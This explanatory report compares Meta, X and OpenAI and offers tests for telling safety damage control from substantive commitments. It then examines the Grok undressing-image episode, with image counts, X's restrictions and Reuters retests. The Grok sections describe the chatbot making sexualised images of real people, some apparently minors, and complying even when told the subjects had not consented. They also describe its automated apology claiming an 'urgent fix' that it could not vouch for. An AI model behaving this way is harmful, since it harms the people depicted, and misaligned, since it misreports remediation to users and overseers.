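# Safety records of Meta, X and OpenAI: telling damage control from substantive commitments

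## The three companies and the harms they are judged on

Meta, X and OpenAI run some of the most widely used social networks and chatbots in the world. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. X, formerly Twitter, shares an owner with the chatbot Grok. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Regulators, researchers and former employees have faulted the safety of all three, and the companies have responded with statements, new rules, new tools and promises. Some of these responses are damage control, which mainly protects the company's reputation, whether or not it reduces the hazard. Others are substantive commitments, promises that change practice in a way that is specific, costly, checkable, enforced and lasting. Knowing what each company sells and who controls it helps to tell the two apart, because these facts largely determine what a promise would cost and who could hold the company to it.

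### Meta

Meta runs free social networks and sells advertising on them. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). On an average day in September, 3.64 billion people used its apps. In August the company also launched Muse, a personal AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user), and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, described Muse Wonder, released the same quarter, as Meta's first frontier model, meaning one at or near the leading edge of general ability.

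So far AI earns Meta money mainly by improving its advertising business. Meta told investors that its AI spending was already increasing advertising revenue, partly through "stronger engagement", meaning that people give its apps more time and attention. Meta's critics want children to give the apps less. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* noted that when Meta settled the American states' lawsuits over teenagers' mental health in August 2026, it agreed to measures meant to limit how much young people use its apps. A rule that reduces teenagers' time on Instagram leaves Meta with less attention to sell to advertisers, whereas a page of advice for parents costs it almost nothing.

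Zuckerberg controls Meta. On 1 October 2026 he owned 13.4% of the company but held about 60.6% of the votes, because his Class B shares carry extra voting power, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). That month Meta announced a class of non-voting shares so that it could raise money for AI without reducing his voting control. A special committee of directors had proposed that his extra votes lapse on events such as his death or departure. He indicated that he would not support this or any other step that would end his voting control. Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote him to make Meta keep a safety promise, though they can complain or sell their shares.

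### X, Grok and SpaceX

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). His AI company xAI, the developer of Grok, acquired X on 28 March 2025, and his rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In May, Musk announced that xAI would dissolve as a separate company, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Regulators who wrote about Grok before that summer called the company xAI.

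X depends on advertising and, to a lesser degree, subscriptions for its revenue. Social Media Today (2026), citing the SpaceX filing, reported that X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025. In 2022, Twitter's revenue was $4.4 billion, about 90% of it from advertising. About 4.4 million people pay for X's premium tiers, and another 1.9 million pay for Grok's.

These sums are small beside SpaceX's other revenue. Its AI division, which includes X, took in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) explained that most of the division's money comes from renting data-centre capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. At its 2025 pace, X's advertising would bring in about $450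 million a quarter, or 3% of company revenue. SpaceX can therefore spare the revenue it loses when advertisers leave X over its safety record, which Twitter could not do as a separate company.

Other shareholders also have little power. Musk expected to hold about 83.6% of the votes after the share sale, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), and his shares let him choose a majority of the board. In it, SpaceX also listed regulation of its AI products and of X among its key risks, warning that it might have to change its products or pay penalties.

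### One owner, two services

In its registration statement, SpaceX presents X and Grok to investors as parts of one business. It reports them in a single AI segment, counts their monthly users together, and calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. Regulators have to treat them as two services, and in Britain that distinction determined the scope of an investigation.

In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was looking into reports that people had used Grok to make and share sexual images of real people. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act broadly applies to services where users see each other's content, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. X belongs to the first group, and the Grok account operates within X. The Act does not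 apply to a standalone chatbot that interacts only with the person using it, does not search multiple websites for its answers and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act does apply to a chatbot, it generally covers images the chatbot makes without searching the internet only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of such images spreading and to take them down quickly. As of 3 February, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was still considering a narrower case against xAI under the rule that services publishing pornography must use effective age checks. Britain's data-protection regulator opened an investigation into both X and xAI.

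So whether the Act covers a picture could depend on where the user asked for it, even when the same model produces the same picture. Similarly, a restriction that the owner announces for X does not necessarily apply in Grok's own app, so anyone weighing the announcement has to check which of the two services it covers.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other businesses for access to its models. It made $20 billion in 2025 and is adding advertisements and AI-powered devices, according to ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*. Advertising would give OpenAI some of Meta's incentive to hold people's attention, which subscriptions create only weakly.

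OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a restructuring announced on 28 October 2025, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects, as well as those of its shareholders. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation still controls the company because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California added safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit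 over new model releases.

Neither Meta nor SpaceX has an equivalent to this formal check, but it is weaker than it would be if the Foundation and the company it oversees had separate boards. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, were also to sit on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board without a vote. OpenAI undertook to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and said one reason for the overlap was to avoid "fragmented governance".

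### Three kinds of harm

The complaints against these companies concern harms that come about in different ways, and the evidence for them differs accordingly.

A social platform can do harm through its design, such as a feed that keeps a child scrolling at night or a setting that lets strangers message minors, and through content that users post and the platform spreads. Such harm usually builds up over many people and long use, so the evidence is often statistical (surveys, internal research, experiments with test accounts). People can therefore dispute how much of a teenager's distress the platform caused.

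With a chatbot or an image tool, the company's own model produces the harmful content, such as a reply that encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves or a fake nude of a classmate. The evidence may be a single transcript or picture, and a tester can type in a similar request to see whether a fix works. Outsiders cannot easily learn how often these tools produce such content, since most of the exchanges are private.

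Severe risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Such a model might help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, or people might lose control of it and be unable to stop it from acting against their instructions. Many of the victims would never have used the product. Because the aim is to prevent even one such disaster, judgments have to rest largely on tests of what a model can do. Outsiders depend on the developer for much of their access to the models and for many of the test results.

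One episode can involve more than one of these harms. In the Grok case, the image tool made the pictures and X spread them, but Ofcom investigated X only for the spreading.

| Company | Social platform: design and content | Chatbot or image tool | Severe risks from advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Main exposure: Facebook, Instagram | Yes: Meta AI, Muse | Recent: Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, dates from 2026 |
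| X and SpaceXAI | Yes: X | Yes: Grok and the image generator Imagine | Yes: the Grok models |
| OpenAI | Slight: its main products are not social networks | Yes: ChatGPT | Main exposure, with ChatGPT: its frontier models |

### Why counting scandals misleads

Meta would probably come out worst in a simple count of lawsuits and fines, and part of the reason has nothing to do with how careful it is. Facebook dates from 2004, while ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and Grok in 2023, so Meta has had far longer to collect cases. It also has far more users. The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly a product of three things:

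incidents reported = number of users × harm per user × share of incidents that become public

Only the middle term measures safety. Suppose two companies have the same number of users. One has 100 serious incidents in a year and publishes 90 of them. The other has 300, of which 30 become known. Counting known incidents makes the second company look three times as safe as the first, when it is three times as dangerous. A ranking based on such counts would reward the second company for its silence and give the first a reason to publish less.

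Even the number of users is hard to establish. Meta counts people per day, while SpaceX counts them per month and includes anyone with an account who used either X or Grok. Social Media Today read SpaceX's filing as putting X at about 550 million monthly users, below the 600 million that X had repeatedly claimed over the previous two years. If the 550 million follows the definition in the amended filing, the figure for X alone is even lower. Tellingly, the smaller number emerged when the company had to file with the securities regulator. But securities law is a poor tool for learning about safety, because it requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Meta's quarterly results include the cost of its settlement and a warning about further trials over young users, but no count of young users harmed.

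Differences in legal exposure also distort the comparison. In February 2026, Ofcom had no case over images made in the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act did not apply, so the lack of a case was not evidence that the service was safe. Fines and settlements are also a poor measure because the companies differ so much in size. Meta's settlement with the states provides for payments of up to about $18.59 billion over ten years, which is less than four weeks of its revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The same sum would have been ten times X's advertising sales for 2025.

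There is no agreed unit for counting. Meta counts 52 attorneys general in that settlement, while the Associated Press counts 48 states. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, having found nearly 44 million violations of the state's consumer law, TheWrap reported. The same conduct could be counted as one scandal or as nearly 44 million violations. For severe risks, there may be nothing to count, because a disaster that is very unlikely in any given year will usually not have happened yet. A count of zero therefore doesn't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one.

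Incident counts can still show a trend within one company if its reporting method stays the same, and they can be compared across companies when the same rule requires them to report the same thing. Otherwise, it is more informative to take one type of hazard at a time and examine what each company committed to do about it and whether it did. Outside groups that grade AI developers also look mostly at practices rather than incident totals.

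### Terms for the paper record

Much of the evidence about such commitments comes from three kinds of document that companies write about themselves. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing advanced AI models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. A systemic risk assessment is a yearly report in which a very large online platform identifies its own risks. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, requires this report, and the European Commission enforces the law against the largest platforms.

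A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so the court can punish a breach. An independent auditor is an outside party with access to a company's records who checks whether the company does what it promised.

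## How to tell damage control from a substantive commitment

After a safety failure, a company usually makes public statements long before it can show that anything has changed. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, by the communication scholar Benoit (1997), classifies what companies say at such times. In his account, an accusation damages a company's image only if an audience it cares about believes both that the company is responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. Because the company's image depends more on these beliefs than on what happened, it can sometimes protect its image by changing the beliefs and nothing else.

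### Five ways to repair an image

Benoit sorts the possible responses into five strategies. Denial and evading responsibility address the belief that the company is to blame. Reducing offensiveness and corrective action address the belief that the act was bad. In an apology, which he calls mortification, the company asks for forgiveness.

| Strategy | What the company does | Benoit's example |
|---|---|---|
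| Denial | Rejects the charge or blames someone else | Coca-Cola called Pepsi's charge that it had raised prices for only some customers "absolutely false" |
| Evading responsibility | Pleads provocation, accident, good intentions, or a lack of knowledge or control | Sears' chairman called wrongful car repairs "inadvertent" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Praises itself, plays down the harm, compares the act with worse ones, cites a higher purpose, attacks the accuser or compensates victims | After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an Exxon official spoke of 300 dead birds, when Alaska had collected tens of thousands |
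| Corrective action | Repairs the damage or promises to prevent a repeat | After a breakdown in its telephone service, AT&T announced billions in spending on reliability |
| Apology | Admits fault and asks for forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone affected |

Of the responses Benoit lists, only corrective action addresses the hazard, and Benoit includes it because hearing about a fix reassures people. A company that intends to repair its product and one that does not can therefore issue the same statement. Some denials are also true. When someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its maker denied responsibility for the deaths, and Benoit counts this among the cases where the accused was innocent. The excuse that events were outside a company's control is especially easy to make about AI. An opinion piece in The National Interest (2026) accused OpenAI of blaming the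 technology for a security failure that resulted from human decisions.

Researchers disagree about which strategy works best. *Prescribing versus describing* reports an experiment in which consumers read different messages about the same harmful product. Reducing offensiveness helped the company's reputation more than any other strategy, including corrective action. In *No Excuses*, Bagley, Stein and colleagues make an empirical case for apology and corrective action instead. If the experiment's result holds even some of the time, a company can win back its reputation without addressing the hazard. Benoit warns that promised fixes can backfire when the company does not deliver them, but in his example, Exxon's boasts about a swift clean-up backfired because newspapers checked them.

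### Decoupling

A company can also be sincere in its announcement, set up the department it promised, and go on working as before. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why this is common. Organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because society regards them as proper, and having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Safety is one of the paper's examples. Once professions and programmes develop around safety or pollution, organisations adopt them.

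Such general rules often fit badly with daily work. Enforcing them strictly would slow the work down and create a public record of failures. So organisations keep the formal policy on paper while daily practice stays as it was, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, managers leave the work to professionals without looking closely, and inspections become ceremonial. Organisations also measure their activity rather than their results. Hospitals, as Meyer and Rowan put it, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. A social network could similarly report how many safety tools it has launched but not how many strangers still manage to message children.

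This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence these ceremonies produce is "in no way fraudulent", since staff assume that everyone is acting in good faith and often work hard to keep things running. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies also tend to accept formal credentials at face value, because an inspection implies distrust. A safety team or a published policy is therefore weak evidence about practice, even when everyone involved is sincere. The theory also predicts that decoupled organisations will try to minimise inspections, so resistance to inspection is a warning sign. It is not proof, since a company may also want to protect trade secrets or its users' privacy.

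### The word "safetywashing"

Critics of AI companies use the word "safetywashing" for safety claims that serve mainly as publicity. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, posted on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It is based on "greenwashing", which refers to companies misleadingly presenting themselves or their products as good for the environment. *Safetywashing* opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it, although Scholl cautions that the source for this might be misleading. The AI example is a new company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

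Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, and Scholl replied that a search before writing had turned up little. A few months later, another writer drafted *Beware safety-washing* before noticing Scholl's post. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought the word into the research literature in *Safetywashing*, narrowing it to mean presenting gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. Researchers can do this unintentionally if their safety test mostly measures general ability. Unlike damage control, safetywashing needs no prior failure, so a company can do it at its launch.

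### Signals that a careless company would not send

Careful and careless companies both announce that they take safety seriously, because saying so takes almost no money or effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an action distinguishes two such types. In its example, an employer cannot see how productive job applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount *y* of education requires *y* in money and effort from the less productive applicants, but only *y*/2 from the more productive ones.

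Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else, so that education brings a gain of 1. The more productive applicants will study if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. The less productive will not bother if *y*\* is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* lies between 1 and 2, and then the employer can tell from an applicant's education how productive the applicant is. The same reasoning gives a signalling condition for companies:

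c(careful) < B < c(careless)

Here B is the benefit of being believed, such as custom, investment or lighter regulation, and c is the cost of sending the signal. In an invented example, B is $100 million. A statement of concern costs any company $1 million, so both types issue one and nobody learns anything from it. Letting in an independent auditor who publishes the findings costs a careful company $20 million in fees and staff time. A careless company pays that $20 million plus $150 million for the repairs and delayed launches the findings force on it. It would lose money, so only the careful company invites the auditor. If the findings stay secret and force no repairs, the audit costs both types $20 million, and outsiders can't use it to tell them apart.

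Expense alone therefore doesn't show that a company is committed to safety. An advertising campaign about safety may be expensive, but it costs a careless company no more than a careful one. A signal can also be informative without making anyone safer. In Spence's example, education reveals productivity without raising it.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 with a somewhat different definition. It counts a statement or action as a costly signal if backing down would harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation. The centre distinguishes four kinds. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, such as a large investment in testing facilities. It can take on continuing costs, such as those of regular verification. And it can make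 an upfront investment that it may later recoup, such as developing models whose workings people can interpret. A company gives up little when it makes a public commitment, so the commitment's value as a signal depends on what happens to the company if it breaks it.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Spence assumed that his job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Large companies make promises year after year, and the fear of losing future business can hold them to their word. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, stated exactly when it will. A firm performs as promised if its prices are far enough above its costs that cheating would forfeit future profits worth more than the immediate gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, had already treated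 lawbreaking in a similar way, as a choice that depends on the gain, the chance of punishment and its size. Together these ideas give a promise-keeping condition. A company keeps its promise out of self-interest when

gain from breaking the promise < p × L

where p is the chance of detection and L is the loss if caught, including fines, lost customers and forced changes to the product.

In an invented example, a company would gain $100 million by breaking a promise and would lose $500 million if caught. If the chance of detection is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million, so the company breaks the promise. An auditor who raises the chance of detection to 0.4 raises the expected loss to $200 million, so the company keeps the promise. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 0.2. Without an auditor, the loss if caught would have to exceed $1 billion for the company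 to keep the promise.

Changes in circumstances can undo the auditor's work. Suppose a rival launches a competing product and the gain from breaking the promise grows to $250 million. The expected loss is still $200 million, so the company breaks a promise it would have kept a month earlier. Delay also reduces the expected loss. If the courts take ten years to impose the $500 million loss and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the loss is worth about $193 million today. With a probability of 0.4, the expected loss is $77 million, again too little to make the company keep its promise.

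The condition covers only self-interest, but managers may keep a promise from conviction or break it by mistake. The condition also treats the company as one person, although the executive who decides to break a promise may bear little of the company's loss. This is a particular worry where other shareholders cannot remove that executive, as at Meta.

### Five questions for any safety announcement

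The two conditions and the theory of decoupling lead to five questions. Is the promise specific, costly, checkable by outsiders, enforced, and lasting?

Unless a promise is specific, people can rarely tell whether the company has broken it, however many are watching. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) contrasts a pledge to be carbon-neutral by 2030 with the claim that sustainability is integral to a company's values. It describes how managers use vagueness to deflect criticism, because they can reject any particular reading of a vague statement and still maintain that they are doing what they said.

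Under the signalling condition, a commitment suggests substance if it requires something a careless company would find hard to bear, such as lost revenue, a delayed product or the publication of bad results. A sum of money means little unless it is compared with the company's income.

A promise is checkable if people outside the company's control can find out whether the company has kept it, for example through test accounts, a court's access to documents, or an independent auditor. Outsiders are necessary because people inside a decoupled organisation have reasons to avoid looking, as does anyone content to read its reports.

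The loss, L, comes from enforcement, which customers can impose by leaving and a court can impose by order. MacLeod reviewed research on contracts that can't cover every eventuality and concluded that how well reputation works depends heavily on the product, and that better law can often help. Reputation is likely to be weakest for harms that customers don't notice or that fall on other people. For example, a fake nude hurts the person in the picture, who may never have used the tool that made it.

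A promise also has to last, because the gain from breaking it changes and public attention fades. Benoit thought Exxon could do little for its image after the spill except wait until most consumers had forgotten. A company that can withdraw a rule or dismiss an auditor whenever it likes will be most tempted to do so when the rule or auditor becomes a burden.

The following invented announcements, about strangers who message children, show the difference.

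| Question | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | "We are strengthening protections for young people" | From 1 March, adults cannot message users under 16 who do not follow them |
| Costly? | A page of advice for parents | A limit on a popular feature, which reduces the time people spend in the app |
| Checkable? | The company reports that its tool works well | Researchers may run test accounts and publish what they find |
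| Enforced? | The company may make exceptions as it sees fit | A court can impose a penalty for each breach |
| Lasting? | The company may end the rule without notice | The rule runs for ten years and only the court can lift it |

The expected loss from breaking a promise is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected, so if either is zero, the expected loss is zero. Adding up the answers as if each were worth one point would miss this. If a breach carries a huge fine but nobody can discover it, or if monitoring is perfect but a breach has no consequences, only the company's goodwill keeps the promise in force.

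### Objections to the distinction

Reputation is one of the main reasons companies fix anything, and a fix made for appearances can protect people as well as any other. After the first Tylenol poisonings, the maker denied fault but introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and after a second incident it gave up capsules. Benoit discusses both steps as image repair. Scholl concedes something similar about greenwashing, guessing that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do slightly more good than harm.

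This is a good argument against sorting responses by motive, but the five questions do not ask about motive. The packaging was specific, it cost money, and any shopper could check it. The objection does show the limits of the question about cost. Changing a default setting may cost a company very little and protect millions of people. Cost helps outsiders decide whether to believe a company about things they cannot see, but it matters much less where they can measure the effect directly.

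A more searching objection concerns promises that a company cannot yet keep. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), on corporate social responsibility (CSR), argued that a gap between a company's words and its actions can lead it to improve. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who wrote that paper, added in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020) that once a company has declared an ideal in public, critics can hold it to its own words. Their example is the oil company Shell, whose lofty talk of sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its conduct. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive interviewed by the researcher Lisa Koep called public statements a "commitment device".

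Talk can also take the place of action. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson held that words in one direction compensate for deeds in the other. On his view, a council for gender equality reassures everyone that someone is dealing with the problem, so the organisation can put off doing anything. Christensen and colleagues dispute his view but accept that this happens. Hershey, Mars and Nestlé all expressed support for ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa from West Africa still depended on child labour. Christensen and colleagues also describe deferment, in which a company keeps its ideal but delays acting on it. When Nike was criticised for unequal pay among its own workers, it delayed action by giving million-dollar grants to promote equality in communities and promising to review its pay policies. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company by Lauriano,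 Reinecke and Etter, found that employees could come to see the company as hypocritical when it failed to live up to its words.

Christensen and colleagues attribute the difference between these cases to pressure. Aspirations change conduct when people inside and outside the company take them seriously and demand that it follow up. In terms of the promise-keeping condition, a public ideal can raise both the chance that someone notices a failure and the penalty for it, but only if others watch for failures and impose the penalty. So it makes sense to treat an aspiration as a promise that can't yet be classified, and to look for a date by which it can be. Without a date, the company can say indefinitely that it is working on it.

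Accusing a company of damage control sounds like claiming to know what its executives were thinking. Christensen and colleagues set sincerity aside in their analysis because a company spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish. A large company also doesn't have a single state of mind. The engineer who builds a safeguard may care only about users, while the executive who approves it is thinking about a hearing next week. So the definitions used here refer to effects and to features of the promise, which outsiders can examine. A verdict of damage control is therefore not a finding of bad faith, and critics who want to allege deception need separate evidence, such as internal documents.

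A commitment can be specific, costly, checkable, enforced and lasting and still target the wrong hazard, preventing a minor harm while a serious one continues. A regulator that checks only whether the company follows its rules would miss this. Someone has to measure the harm itself before and after the change, and the company often holds most of the data.

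## Grok's undressing images and the restrictions X announced

Around New Year 2026, anyone with an X account could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and see the result appear in public. Within two weeks, X and its owner, xAI, warned users, then introduced a paywall, then banned some kinds of edit. Reporters and researchers tested the restrictions almost at once, so readers can compare what the companies announced with what the tool still did.

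### How the edits spread

xAI was already selling sexual content. Fortune (2026) traced the problem to Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that xAI launched in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult material. Just before Christmas the company added a button that let users edit any picture on X, and complaints followed, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also tag Grok's account in a reply, and the account would post the altered picture there.

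The volume jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

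The earliest apology came from the chatbot. On 28 December, Grok's account apologised for a sexualised picture of two young girls, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a later Grok post that mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix. The model generates the account's posts, so neither one shows that anyone at xAI had decided to fix anything.

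Musk warned on 3 January, and X repeated in a statement on 4 January, that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Benoit would class this as shifting the blame. Musk and X threatened users but promised no change to the tool, and Fortune reported that people could still generate undressing images of women on 6 January.

### Counting the images

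Bouchaud (2026) made the first large count in *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics. It covered 25 December to 1 January and drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that the account had produced. A language model classed at least a quarter of the posts as requests for images. The group's later policy brief overstates this finding by describing all 50,000 as image requests. Of the replies that summoned Grok, 97.5% were to someone else's post.

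Google's Gemini model then labelled who appeared in each image, how old they looked and what they wore. It classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people as women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. This figure includes people in ordinary clothes and adults aged 18, so it is not a count of sexualised children. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Because this search covered only the images Gemini had flagged, it would have missed any child Gemini classified as an adult.

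The better-known figure of 23,000 images of children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) described the classification as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that people had reviewed the sample manually. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the images as sexualised and 101 of those as probably showing children. It then scaled up:

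101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

So the estimate rests on 101 pictures. Random sampling justifies the scaling, and chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The ages are a bigger source of doubt, because the group had to judge from appearance alone whether the person in an altered image was a child. If it had mistaken 25 adults for children, correcting the error would lower the estimate to about 17,600. Correcting for any children mistaken for adults would raise it.

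CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The count therefore can't show how many of the people were real, how many had consented, or how many images broke the law. Some later accounts left out these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate based on how the images looked, not a minimum count of images that met a legal definition.

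Conger and colleagues used a narrower measure, counting only sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's share was 65%, but it included men and children. All of these counts cover only images the account posted publicly, not those people made privately in Grok's own app and website.

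CCDH also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, eleven days after X's statement about illegal content.

### What each restriction covered

On 8 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users (AI Forensics dates the change to the 9th). Verified users had made 22% of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall shut out most of the people using the tool but did not limit what subscribers could make with it. It also brought in money. X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose 18% in a single day, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit, summarised in Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The paywall's extent was unclear at the time. TechSpot first reported that image generation on X was behind a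 paywall, then added "not paywalled" to its headline.

On 14 January, X announced wider restrictions. It said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. International Business Times' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes* later reported that the company had also blocked people from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". X did not specify the places.

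Many readers understood the promise to be much broader. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) opened by reporting that xAI was stopping people from using Grok for such images at all, and only then quoted the sentence about the account. But people could also reach the model through the Grok features built into X, or through the separate app and website, where Grok Imagine was available.

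| Restriction | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall, 8 January | Image requests to the Grok account on X | Anything a subscriber asked for; the standalone app and website |
| Account ban, 14 January | Edits by the Grok account that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users | The standalone app and website; the ban did not name the Grok button in X |
| Country blocks, 14 January | Images of people in revealing clothing, where they are illegal | Countries where they are legal, which the company did not list |
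| Limits on the standalone service, January | Making or viewing images of real people in revealing attire | In principle little, but testers still obtained such images |
| British limits, announced in October | Pornographic images in the standalone service, and sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots | Users outside Britain |

X largely enforced the account ban. AI Forensics found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before X's announcement, so the paywall or some unannounced change must have caused much of it. Researchers quoted in *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* thought the company had disabled the function on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis afterwards but still put women in leotards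 and one-piece swimsuits.

X could therefore describe its account accurately while the same owner's model kept making the pictures elsewhere. Diciu, writing for the broadcaster LBC, reported that journalists at The Guardian had used the standalone app to turn photographs of fully clothed, real women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, and could then post the clips on X. Their test shows that this was possible, but not how often it worked.

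### The retests

Reuters put numbers on the problem. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented backgrounds in which the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* carried the results:

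| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 requests that Grok fulfilled, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Grok said the request was inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures. In other cases it did not respond, gave a generic error or produced images of somebody else, so some of the failures may have been faults rather than safeguards.

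Reuters could not tell whether the second figure was lower because the company had changed something or by chance. If the prompts are treated as independent, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Journalists also designed the requests as a test, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users succeeded. The comparison with other chatbots is more informative. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI's competitors had already built safeguards that Grok lacked.

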